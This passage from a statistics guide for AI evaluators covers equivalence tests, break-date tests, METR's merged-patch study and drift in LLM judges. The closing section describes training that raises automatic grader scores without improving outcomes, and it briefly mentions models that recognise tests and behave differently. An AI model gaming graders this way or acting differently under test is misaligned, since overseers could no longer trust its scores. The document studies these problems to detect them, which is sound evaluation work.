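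| Design | Multiplier | Labels per release, change of 0.10 | Labels per release, change of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, one answer each | 1.0 | 318 | 1,270 |
| New prompts, five answers each | 2.2 | 700 | 2,790 |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 0.8 | 254 | 1,020 |
| Same prompts, five answers each | 1.2 | 381 | 1,520 |

When expert labels are the main expense, labeling one answer to each of many prompts makes the best use of the budget. Labeling five answers per prompt loses much less precision if both releases answer the same prompts, because most of the dependence between answers to the same prompt then cancels in the comparison.

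Before collecting data, the team should set δ to the smallest change that would affect a decision. Computing power from the estimated change instead is a misuse that Kotawala also warns against, because it gives no information beyond the p-value. For example, when the p-value is just below 0.05, the sample is always about half the size that the formula would require for a change of the estimated size.

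The formula also relies on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such approximations understate uncertainty when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Equivalence tests

Suppose a team collects 318 independent labels per release and estimates that the slope fell by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.036 and a p-value of 0.26. The team would be wrong to report that the relation is stable, because the 95% interval for the change, −0.11 to +0.03, includes a fall large enough to matter. Pooling the two samples because a test like this didn't reject the hypothesis of no change would also introduce bias.

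To support a claim of stability, the team needs an *equivalence test*. The team first chooses a margin, the largest change in slope it could tolerate. With a margin of 0.05, a tolerable change could shift the expected harmful share by at most 10 percentage points for outputs scoring two standard deviations above average. The null hypothesis is now that the change is at least as large as the margin, so the data must provide evidence against a change that large.

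The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the change is above −0.05, and the other tests whether it is below +0.05. Both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.099 to +0.019, so the change is not significant, but it has not been shown to be equivalent to zero either. The team has too few labels to tell whether the relation is stable.

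The next table adds three other possible results, with the same σ and s:

| Labels per release | Estimated change | p-value for no change | 90% interval | Significant | Equivalent within ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | −0.04 | 0.26 | −0.099 to +0.019 | No | No |
| 1,270 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.069 to −0.011 | Yes | No |
| 1,270 | −0.01 | 0.58 | −0.039 to +0.019 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −0.02 | 0.002 | −0.030 to −0.010 | Yes | Yes |

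In the last row, the relation has almost certainly changed, but by too little to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports results of this kind. Four of 12 models did significantly better in one language than the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 percentage points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

With a margin of ±0.10, the top row would also count as equivalent, so a team that chooses its margin after seeing the interval can often choose one that gives the result it wants. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

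Equivalence usually takes more labels than people expect. If the true change is zero, a margin of Δ requires

n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² σ² / (Δ² s²)

for 80% power, which is about 350 labels per release for a margin of 0.10 and 1,390 for 0.05. Singh's published tables use 0.84 in place of 1.28. That is too low when the true difference is zero, because the estimate can then miss the margin on either side, and the resulting sample sizes give only about 60% power. They should be nearly 40% larger. The requirement also rises steeply if there is a small real change. With a margin of 0.10 and a true change of 0.05, it is about 1,000 labels per release.

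Kaplan's study shows how to report a non-significant result. It used 30 self-interest questions with six paraphrases each, and resampled whole questions because the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three. Llama 3.1 8B gave the desired answer 2.2 percentage points less often after fine-tuning on correct medical advice. The test could reliably detect only changes of at least 10.8 points, so Kaplan reports only that the test detected no change, and says it can't rule out a change of 5 points.

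An equivalence result applies only to the settings tested. For a version of Qwen3.5-9B whose training data contained 75% harmful medical advice, the interval was narrow enough to place the change within 3 points when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often than the comparison version.

The same reasoning applies to sharing a calibration. In Fiedler's maths comparison, where sharing the calibration gave a misleading result, the interval for the difference in J included both zero and some large differences. A team that wants to share a calibration should therefore set its margin for the grader's error rates well below the gap it hopes to measure.

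Equal slopes don't make two relations equivalent, because one line may lie above the other. Clinical researchers comparing dose-response curves test the largest gap between the curves, and *Equivalence of dose response curves* (2015) and *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters* (2019) develop bootstrap tests for it. The method is simpler for straight lines, because the largest gap over a range of scores is always at one end. The team can check whether the 90% intervals for the gaps at the lowest and highest scores both lie inside the margin.

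In the running example with 200 labels per release, the estimated gap at a score of 1 is exactly zero, but its 90% interval runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points. A team with an equivalence margin of 5 points could not call the releases equivalent even at that score.

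## Several releases, trends and unknown break dates

Most evaluators soon have more than two releases to compare. The interaction regression extends to R releases if the team takes one as the baseline and gives every other release r its own marker D_r:

Y = a + bS + Σ c_r D_r + Σ d_r (S × D_r) + error, where the sums run over the other R − 1 releases.

A *joint test* tests the hypothesis that every c_r and d_r is zero. This imposes two restrictions with two releases, eight with five and 18 with ten. The team computes a robust or clustered Wald statistic as before and compares it with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of restrictions. Stata's *estat sbknown* runs this kind of test on time-ordered data when the analyst supplies the break dates.

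Changing the baseline release doesn't affect the joint test, but it does change the individual coefficients, because each d_r is a difference from the baseline. If the baseline sample happened to give an unusually steep line, every later release will seem to have a flatter one. A team that wants to know where a change occurred should therefore compare each release with the one before it.

### Comparing each release with the one before

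Ten releases give nine such comparisons. If nothing changed and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The tests aren't quite independent, because neighbouring comparisons share a release. If release 5's slope estimate is too high by chance, the slope seems to rise from release 4 to 5 and fall from 5 to 6. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one false alarm only to about 33%.

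The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with nine tests each p-value must be below 0.05/9 = 0.0056. Holm's method, which is never less sensitive, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, two changes are significant under Holm's method but only one under Bonferroni's. Both methods are valid when the tests are dependent.

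The correction increases the number of labels needed. In the earlier example, detecting a slope change of 0.10 with 80% power took 318 labels per release. At the stricter level it takes about 530.

### Steady drift

The relation may also move a little with every update. A team can test for this by letting the slope change in proportion to the release date t, while each release keeps its own intercept a_r:

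Y = a_r + bS + g(S × t) + error.

The coefficient g is the change in slope per year. Because g is a single number estimated from all the releases, this test is very sensitive to steady drift, but it can miss other patterns. The table gives the chance that each of three tests detects a change in slope, for ten evenly spaced releases with 200 independent labels each, a standardised score and an error standard deviation of 0.45.

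| | Joint test | Neighbouring releases, corrected | Drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope falls by 0.01 at every update | 46% | 6% | 81% |
| Slope falls by 0.09 halfway and stays there | 91% | 25% | 97% |
| Slope is 0.09 lower in release 6 only | 40% | 36% | 5% |

The first row shows the risk for teams that compare each new release only with its predecessor. Each fall is small enough that the comparison looks fine, but the nine falls add up to 0.09. Keeping one old release as a fixed reference would reveal the total fall.

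The drift test does well in the middle row, where the slope changed in a single step, because a step halfway through looks much like a trend. A significant g is therefore poor evidence that the change was gradual. To check, the team can test whether separate slopes fit better than a straight-line drift. With ten releases, the separate slopes need eight more coefficients. If the team doesn't expect a particular pattern, the joint test is the safest choice, and corrected comparisons can then show where the change happened.

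### When nobody announced the update

Some developers replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name. Suppose an evaluator has experts label 20 random answers a day from such a service, or 7,300 in a year. The relation between scores and outcomes may have changed during that year, but the evaluator doesn't know when.

In 1960, the economist Richard Quandt proposed computing the test at every possible date and keeping the largest value. The method spread only after others worked out how large that value tends to be when nothing has changed. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains that the usual theory fails because the break date is a parameter only if there is a break. In a log with no break, there is no true date to estimate, and the search finds the date at which chance produced the largest difference.

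The *Quandt–Andrews test* has three steps:

1. Leave out dates near either end, where one side would have too few labels. The usual rule excludes the first and last 15%, or 55 days at each end of a year.
2. At every remaining date, split the log in two and compute the Wald statistic for a difference between the halves.
3. Compare the largest statistic with a critical value that allows for the search.

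Andrews (2003), in a correction to the tables published under the same title, gives these 5% critical values:

| Dates searched | One coefficient | Two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 20% of the log | 6.40 | 9.13 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

An analyst who searched the middle 70% of days for a change in slope and used the ordinary threshold of 3.84 would find a break in a stable log about 40% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for all 255 candidate days would be too strict, with a threshold of nearly 14. Moving the split by one day moves only 20 labels from one side to the other, so neighbouring dates give nearly the same statistic and the search is equivalent to far fewer than 255 separate tests.

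The higher threshold matters less when labels are plentiful. To detect a slope change of 0.10 in the middle of the log with 80% power, a test at a known date needs 636 labels in total, and a search for an unknown date needs at most about 1,160.

An analyst who looks at a plot and then tests the date where it bends has also searched for a break, even if they compute only one statistic. In the discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, which concerns how quickly AI systems have become able to complete longer tasks, someone looked at the plot and suggested that the breakpoint could be as late as mid-2024 if that better matched a plausible cause. A date chosen this way should be tested against the critical value for a search.

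### When the scores change too

Andrews's critical values assume that the distribution of the explanatory variable is stable. In his lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) warns that if the variable's mean or variance shifts, a large test statistic may reflect that shift and not a change in the relation. This is a serious problem for evaluators, because a new model often changes the distribution of scores.

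Hansen's remedy is a bootstrap that holds the explanatory variables at their observed values, generates artificial outcomes with no break, and repeats the whole search on them at least 1,000 times. In his example, a forecasting equation for American GDP with seven coefficients, the largest Wald statistic was 27. The published critical values give a p-value of 0.008, but the bootstrap gives 0.106. Sample size also contributes to this difference, because the ordinary version of the test rejects far too often in small samples.

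O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) found in *Testing Parameter Stability* that unequal noise also makes Andrews's critical values unreliable in time-series models, and they too recommend a bootstrap. For yes-or-no labels, the evaluator can adapt the bootstrap described earlier for two releases. The evaluator fits one relation to the whole log, draws new labels from that relation while keeping every score and date, and records the largest statistic from each artificial log.

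Hansen's version requires errors that are unrelated over time. If a news event brings a week of similar prompts that all mislead the grader, the log can appear to have a break in that week. Resampling would then have to keep related answers together.

### Dating the break

The natural estimate of the break date is the one that leaves the smallest residual sum of squares. How precisely the data determine it depends on the size of the change. For a change of δ in the slope, with a standardised score and error standard deviation σ, a standard 95% interval extends about

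11σ²/δ² labels

on either side of the estimate. With σ = 0.45 and δ = 0.10, this is 223 labels, or 11 days at 20 labels a day. A change of 0.05 would stretch it to about 45 days. A longer log wouldn't narrow the interval, because labels from months before the break say nothing about the exact day. The evaluator would need more labels per day around the likely date.

This formula gives intervals that are too narrow when the break is small. In Hansen's GDP equation, it puts the break between 1979 and 1982. Elliott and Müller's more cautious method gives a range from 1981 to 2011, so the break date remains very uncertain. Even for the volatility of GDP, where the evidence for a break is strong, the formula's interval covers about half a year and the cautious one covers 13 years. Hansen notes that the cautious intervals may be wider than necessary.

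An estimated break date also tends to exaggerate the difference between the slopes before and after it, because the date is chosen to make the two periods look different. Elliott and Müller (2008) show in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference* that treating the estimated date as known produces too many false positives and overly narrow intervals unless the break is large, even though large-sample theory allows it if the break is real.

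The search is weakest for recent updates, which often matter most, because it leaves out the last 15% of the log. Hansen describes a test that Andrews designed for this case. It measures how badly the latest block of labels fits the relation, then does the same for every earlier block of equal length. The p-value is the share of earlier blocks that fit at least as badly. Unlike the predictive Chow test, this test doesn't require normal errors. However, a year contains only 52 separate weeks, so a test of the last week can't show much more than that its fit was the worst of the year.

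### More than one break

A developer may replace the model several times in a year, so the relation may change more than once. Trying every pair of dates for two breaks, or every triple for three, soon becomes impractical. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, made this search feasible for any number of breaks.

Their algorithm uses the fact that the residual sum of squares of one segment depends only on where the segment starts and ends. A year of daily dates has 66,795 possible segments, and a computer can fit a line to each. The best two-break division of the log up to day t consists of the best one-break division up to some earlier day plus one final segment. The program therefore finds the best one-break division for every t, uses those to find the best two-break divisions, and continues in the same way for more breaks.

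Adding breaks never makes the fit worse, so the residual sum of squares alone can't determine how many there are. The analyst can test each additional break with a suitable critical value, or use a criterion that penalises extra coefficients. A simpler, sequential approach is to test the whole log, split it at the estimated break, and test each part again until no test rejects. Hansen's refinement is to re-estimate the first break date after finding the second, because the first estimate is less precise when the second break isn't modelled.

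### Why dated releases need a different test

These methods suit a long log with many labels on both sides of every candidate date. They are a poor choice for five dated releases because they needlessly lose power when the relation can change at only four known points. Comparing the samples before and after each of the four points, with a Bonferroni correction, gives a threshold of 8.8 for two coefficients, compared with 11.7 for a search over the middle 70% of a continuous log.

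A search for a break date is even less useful if each release contributes only one average. A straight line has two coefficients, so fitting separate lines to groups of two and three releases leaves one degree of freedom to measure scatter. *TasteVal*, which scanned release dates for a break in research ability, required at least three models on either side, which is impossible with five releases.

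Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows that much can remain uncertain even with a longer series. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted later releases. Two separate lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, best described three of the measures. The reasoning line started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single measure. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which limits the power to detect a break. All four measures cover only scores, so they can't show whether the relation between scores and any outcome changed.

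### METR's study of merged code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the most detailed published comparison, across several models, of a score with an outcome that takes a lot of work to measure. It used 95 coding issues from three of SWE-bench Verified's 12 repositories. Four maintainers (two for scikit-learn, one for Sphinx and one for pytest) judged 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

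METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written a patch. The maintainers reviewed in waves and saw each issue at most once per wave, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient when issues came up again. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests in the patches, which favours the models.

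The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

The main results, with standard errors in brackets, are differences between the pass rate and the merge rate in percentage points:

| | Average gap | Yearly growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
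| Adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, models at the frontier when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| Adjusted, pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The average gap is large in every row. It remains after allowing for uncertainty in the human baseline, which METR's standard errors leave out. The baseline is based on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points.

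The growth of the gap is much less certain. The gap seems to have shrunk in scikit-learn, while in Sphinx and pytest it grew by more than 20 points a year. Differences this large would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.01), so the overall figure of 9.6 points a year averages trends that probably differ. Because Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, the data can't separate the effect of the repository from the effect of the reviewer's standards.

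Restricting the sample to frontier models removes only GPT-5, but the estimate falls by more than half, to 4.1. Judging by the release dates and the number of patches, dropping one of five models should raise the standard error from 5.5 to about 6, but METR reports 12.1. The estimate would be far from significant with either standard error. METR regards the slower growth of merge rates as only suggestive.

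### A wider gap without a changed relation

If maintainers always accept the same share of passing patches, the gap grows with the pass rate, as in the earlier example with 30 and 63 passes. METR's figures can be used to check how much of the growth this explains. METR shows the merge rates only as a chart, but their average can be calculated from the adjusted and unadjusted gaps. The adjustment divides every merge rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. This reduced the average gap by 10.7 points, so the average merge rate before adjustment must be about 10.7/0.47, or 23%, and the average pass rate about 58%. The same calculation for the trends gives a yearly rise of about 28 points in the pass rate and 12.5 points in the unadjusted merge rate. The numbers of passing patches and the models' release dates also give 28 points a year for the pass rate, which supports the calculation.

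After adjustment, the merge rate averages 58% of the pass rate, so the gap is 42% of the pass rate. If that proportion stayed constant, a pass rate rising 28 points a year would widen the gap by about 12 points a year. METR observed a widening of 9.6 points a year, so the trend provides no evidence that a pass has become a worse guide to merging. If anything, the fitted lines imply that the share of passing patches maintainers accepted rose slightly, from about 36% at the first release to 40% at the last (before adjustment).

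METR's comparison does show that someone who reads the benchmark pass rate as a merge rate will overestimate progress, whether or not the relation between the two has changed. The overestimate grows with the pass rate.

A test of the relation itself needs the merge rate among passing patches, the only part of the relation that METR's main data can estimate. An appendix charts it for each model, based on these numbers of patches:

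| | Passing patches | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

With acceptance rates near 50%, the difference between groups of 30 and 63 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 31 points. A trend fitted to all 265 patches is only slightly more sensitive. It could reliably detect a change of about 22 points a year, or 29 over the whole period. If the acceptance rate had fallen from 60% to 40%, the study would probably not have detected it.

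The last two columns of the table give METR's estimates of the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, on which a model succeeds half the time. They are among the few results that METR prints separately for each model. The horizon measured by tests rises with every release, but the one judged by maintainers goes up and down. METR warns against relying heavily on these trends, because most of the tasks are of similar length and estimating the horizons requires extrapolation. Its 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

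Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches suggest changes between releases that a single acceptance rate can miss. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main change was from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models. A team could learn more by recording why experts reject each output and testing each reason separately for changes.

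The 31 failing patches give a rough idea of how often maintainers would merge a patch that fails the tests. They covered 27 issues, and a maintainer would have merged a failing patch for only one of them (3.7%). However, the 95% interval extends to about 19%, and METR didn't choose these patches at random. The uncertainty affects older models more because more of their patches fail. If the rate were 19%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain about 12 merges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about six, so the merge rate would have grown more slowly than METR estimated.

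METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) shows how much the relation can depend on the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 issues, but METR's own staff judged none of the 15 patches they reviewed ready to merge. Human solutions to those issues changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Putting both studies on one timeline would therefore show a large improvement that mostly reflects smaller tasks and different reviewers.

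### A step, a slope or no change

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a stronger conclusion from METR's merge rates. It argues that they rose in one step towards the end of 2024 and haven't improved since. To test this, it leaves out one model at a time, fits a curve to the other four and measures the squared error in predicting the missing one. The average error is 0.0129 for a steady upward slope and 0.0117 for a step, but a constant rate has the lowest error, at 0.0100.

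The post infers that language models made no progress in programming for over a year, but its own results give reason to doubt this. The typical leave-one-out errors are 11.4 percentage points for the slope, 10.8 for the step and 10.0 for the constant rate. Taken literally, that ranking would mean that there was no improvement in late 2024 either, because the constant rate also beats the step. With so few data points, leave-one-out comparisons tend to favour the curve with the fewest coefficients, since each extra coefficient adds noise to the predictions.

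Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came before the step, so when the procedure leaves that model out, the remaining four contain no information about the earlier level. The slope has to extrapolate eight months backwards to make the same prediction. The ranking may therefore depend heavily on how each method handles this one model.

Sampling error alone could hide substantial progress after the step. The four later models span only seven months, and each model's merge rate is based on 95 issues. A yearly trend fitted to these four has a standard error of about 10 points, so flat results are compatible with continued growth at the 12.5 points a year implied by METR's full sample. Across all five models, that growth is about three times its sampling error, which is fairly good evidence that merge rates rose at some point. However, this calculation treats the five models as the only ones of interest and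 ignores scatter between models.

The reanalysis also uses the merge rate over all 95 issues. That rate depends on both how often a model passes the tests and how often maintainers accept a passing patch, so neither a step nor a flat line in it would show whether the relation between scores and outcomes had changed. Five averages can support the claim that merge rates are well below pass rates, and probably that both have risen since mid-2024, but they can't distinguish a step from a gradual trend.

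The individual patches contain more information than the five averages. A team with access to them could take the passing patches, regress the merge decision on four release markers, clustering by issue, and test the markers jointly. But detecting a 10-point change in acceptance between two releases, with rates near 50%, would take about 390 passing patches from each. At the pass rates in METR's study, the best model would produce only about 330 passing patches from all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

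Later models have removed that obstacle. Vals AI, which has archived the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 5 solves at least 90% of the issues at every difficulty level and about 97% overall. When nearly every patch passes, the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate is almost exactly the share of passing patches that maintainers reject, so a trend in the gap would measure the relation itself. A new study would have to rerun the older models, because METR's patches came from Epoch AI's harness before its February 2026 upgrade.

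## Why the relation changes: replaced graders, training toward the test and recognised tests

A significant release term shows that the relation between scores and outcomes differs between two samples, but it doesn't identify the cause. The prompt set may have changed, or the grader, which teams often replace at about the same time as the model. The developer may also have trained the new release in a way that raises scores without improving outcomes, the release's training data may have contained the test questions, or the release may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

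### Scoring both releases with both graders

Suppose the old grader scored release A's answers and a new grader scored release B's. Experts found that 60% of release A's flagged answers were harmful, and 40% of release B's. To find out why the share differs, the team can use a *crossed design*, in which both graders score the answers from both releases. The table shows four possible results. All of them fit the original comparison, which did not include the new grader's scores for release A or the old grader's scores for release B.

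| Harmful share of flagged answers | A, old grader | A, new grader | B, old grader | B, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the grader changed | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Only the release changed | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| New grader errs more on release B only | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Both changed, in opposite directions | 60% | 30% | 80% | 40% |

In the third row, the new grader works as well as the old one on release A's answers but raises more false alarms on release B's, perhaps because of their style. In the last row, release B's flagged answers are more often harmful than release A's whichever grader the team uses, so the original comparison showed the difference in the wrong direction.

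The crossed design needs no extra expert labels, because an answer's label stays the same whichever grader scores it. With 200 labelled answers per release, the team needs 800 grader ratings instead of 400. If the team chose which answers to label by the old grader's score, the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the relation for the old grader but not for the new one. The team then has to weight each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection.

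In the regression, each labelled answer appears twice, once with each grader's score. Let M equal 1 for rows with the new grader's score. The model is

Y = a + bS + cD + d(S × D) + eM + f(S × M) + g(D × M) + h(S × D × M) + error.

The coefficients c and d compare the releases under the old grader, and e and f compare the graders on release A's answers. g and h measure how the effect of replacing the grader differs between release B and release A. For flagged answers (S = 1), g + h is zero in the first two rows of the table and −20 percentage points in the third. The standard errors should be clustered by answer, or by prompt if both releases answered the same prompts.

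When the old grader is no longer available, the team can still score release A's answers with the new grader, if it kept them, and compare the releases on that basis. This is enough to recognise a change in the grader alone. But without the old grader's scores for release B, the team can't tell whether the release changed or the new grader errs more on release B.

A provider may also update a judge without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects this by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Since the answers and labels never change, only a change in the judge can move the gap between its scores and the labels. Anchor prompts differ in that each new release answers them afresh. After each rescored answer, the method updates a measure of the evidence that the average gap has moved. This measure starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average if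 the judge is unchanged, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team looks. By contrast, a standard test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

In Li's main experiment, the method classified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge change in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly classified this as a judge change in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. If the monitored scores and the fixed answers trigger alarms at about the same time, the method attributes them to the judge, so it can miss a real decline that happens alongside a judge update. It also can't detect judge errors that affect only the new release's answers, because the fixed set contains none of those answers.

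### Three judge updates on the same proposals

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests how much a routine judge update can change scoring. Old and new versions of three open-weight judges scored the same machine learning research proposals, which came from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. The 48 anchor proposals included 12 clean ones and 12 with known flaws, and a larger pool was used to check the results. *Separation* is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, in standard deviations (SD).

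| | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation | Top 30% of proposals replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Newer judges are therefore not always stricter, although some teams assume they are. Gemma's shift on the pool could be zero, but the Qwen and Mistral shifts are clear. Mistral's average is not very informative, though, because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score.

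The new Mistral still read the proposals, even though the spread in its scores collapsed. It wrote a specific justification for each one, and the number of defects it listed separated clean anchors from flawed ones at least as well as the previous version's did. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread, and the same version easily separated good code from bad in code review. A judge that works on one task with one prompt may therefore fail when either changes, so a team should test the exact combination of judge, task and prompt it plans to use.

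The 59% figure for Mistral partly reflects noise. With 86% of pairs tied, the choice of the top 30% depends heavily on how the pipeline breaks ties. The old version also replaced 38% of its own selection when it scored the pool again. After allowing for such noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 14 percentage points of turnover to the Mistral update, 12 to Qwen's and 35 to Gemma's, although Gemma's average score on the pool barely moved.

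The gap between the old and new judges may exist because the new ones know more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes on each proposal. The notes closed little of the gap, and effects of 0.14 SD or more were unlikely. Irrelevant notes in the same format had about as much effect as real ones.

### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

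Zhang and Yang describe a judge as a formula that weighs several qualities of a proposal, adds a constant and converts the total into a score. An update can change the constant, the weights or the conversion.

If only the constant changes (a moved origin), every proposal moves by the same amount on the underlying scale and the order stays the same. If the weights change, the order of some proposals changes too. Two proposals with the same old score can then have different new scores, so no formula based on the old score alone can predict the new one. If the conversion flattens, the judge loses resolution and gives nearly every proposal the same score. For each change, the table shows how it appears in the audit, the remedy, and the effect on the pooled regression when the team has replaced only the grader.

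| | Sign in the audit | Remedy | Effect on the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | Over half the scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use the new judge | The slope can hardly be estimated |
| Changed order | The versions' rankings agree less with each other than each does with its own repeat | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old judge | The slope and the scatter can both change |
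| Moved origin | The versions disagree on over 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Fit a calibration from old to new scores | The intercept changes but not the slope |

The audit checks for these changes in the order shown and takes about 200 judge calls. It should include both clean and flawed examples. About 24 anchors are enough for a judge that still works properly.

No single shift could recalibrate Gemma's old scores, because the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals but 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. These changes probably made the judge better, since the new Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A break in the relation can therefore mean that the new grader is more accurate, in which case going back to the old one would make the evaluation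 worse.

Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds after seeing part of their data, then tested them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions, so the audit recommended calibration. The audit found the right kind of problem but underestimated its size, since on the pool the shift was 0.73 SD and the disagreement 33%. Calibration reduced the disagreement to 19%. DeepSeek's larger Pro model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its Flash model, and the audit again recommended calibration.

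However, the rule for a changed order seems too sensitive. Following it literally would also mean rescoring for Qwen and the GPT pair, because in both cases the versions agreed less with each other than with their own repeats. But Zhang and Yang treat both as suitable for calibration. A team that has kept its old outputs can usually rescore them all instead of deciding whether calibration is enough, which takes one judge call per output.

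Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether two judges are interchangeable. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on datasets with human judgements. After correction for multiple tests, only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges showed a significant gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

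But McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used, only checks whether one judge is right more often than the other on the examples where they differ. A new judge that corrects 50 of the old one's errors and makes 50 new ones would pass. Two judges that are each 85% accurate could disagree on up to 30% of yes-or-no verdicts. The audit also found that the judges differed widely in bias. Padding an answer with irrelevant text misled the smallest Qwen3 55% of the time, but the MiniMax judges only about 13%. Replacing a judge that favours long answers would probably change a wordy release's score more than a concise one's, and the difference would appear in g and h.

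### Training that raises the score but not the outcome

If the crossed design rules out the grader as the cause and the prompts are the same, the relation probably changed because of the release itself. Developers sometimes train models against automatic graders like those that evaluators use. Training then rewards anything that improves the rating, whether or not it improves the outcome.

In the running example, a quarter of release A's answers get a 9. Suppose training teaches release B to add reassuring warnings, so that half of the answers that would have got a 9 now get a 1, although they are no less harmful. The average rating falls from 4 to 3, but 25% of the answers are still harmful. Among answers rated 1, the harmful share rises from 10% to 18%. The fitted line changes from 0.05 + 0.05S to 0.1375 + 0.0375S, so c is positive and d is negative. If the warnings instead lowered every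 rating by the same amount, only c would change.

Zhang and Yang tested a mild form of this optimisation. A separate model revised 40 proposals over six rounds, using a judge's feedback each time, and the scores rose by 0.30 SD. A judge from another family then compared these revisions with general revisions made without feedback, to check whether they had only exploited the first judge's quirks. The difference was 0.06 SD (interval −0.17 to +0.30), so there was no clear sign of gains specific to one judge.

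This is only weak reassurance. The experiment could only rule out judge-specific gains of 0.26 SD or more, which is nearly as large as the whole improvement. It also changed the text of the proposals rather than the weights of a model, and six rounds of revision optimise against a judge much less than training does. Human experts didn't rate the revised proposals, so the experiment didn't measure the outcome itself.

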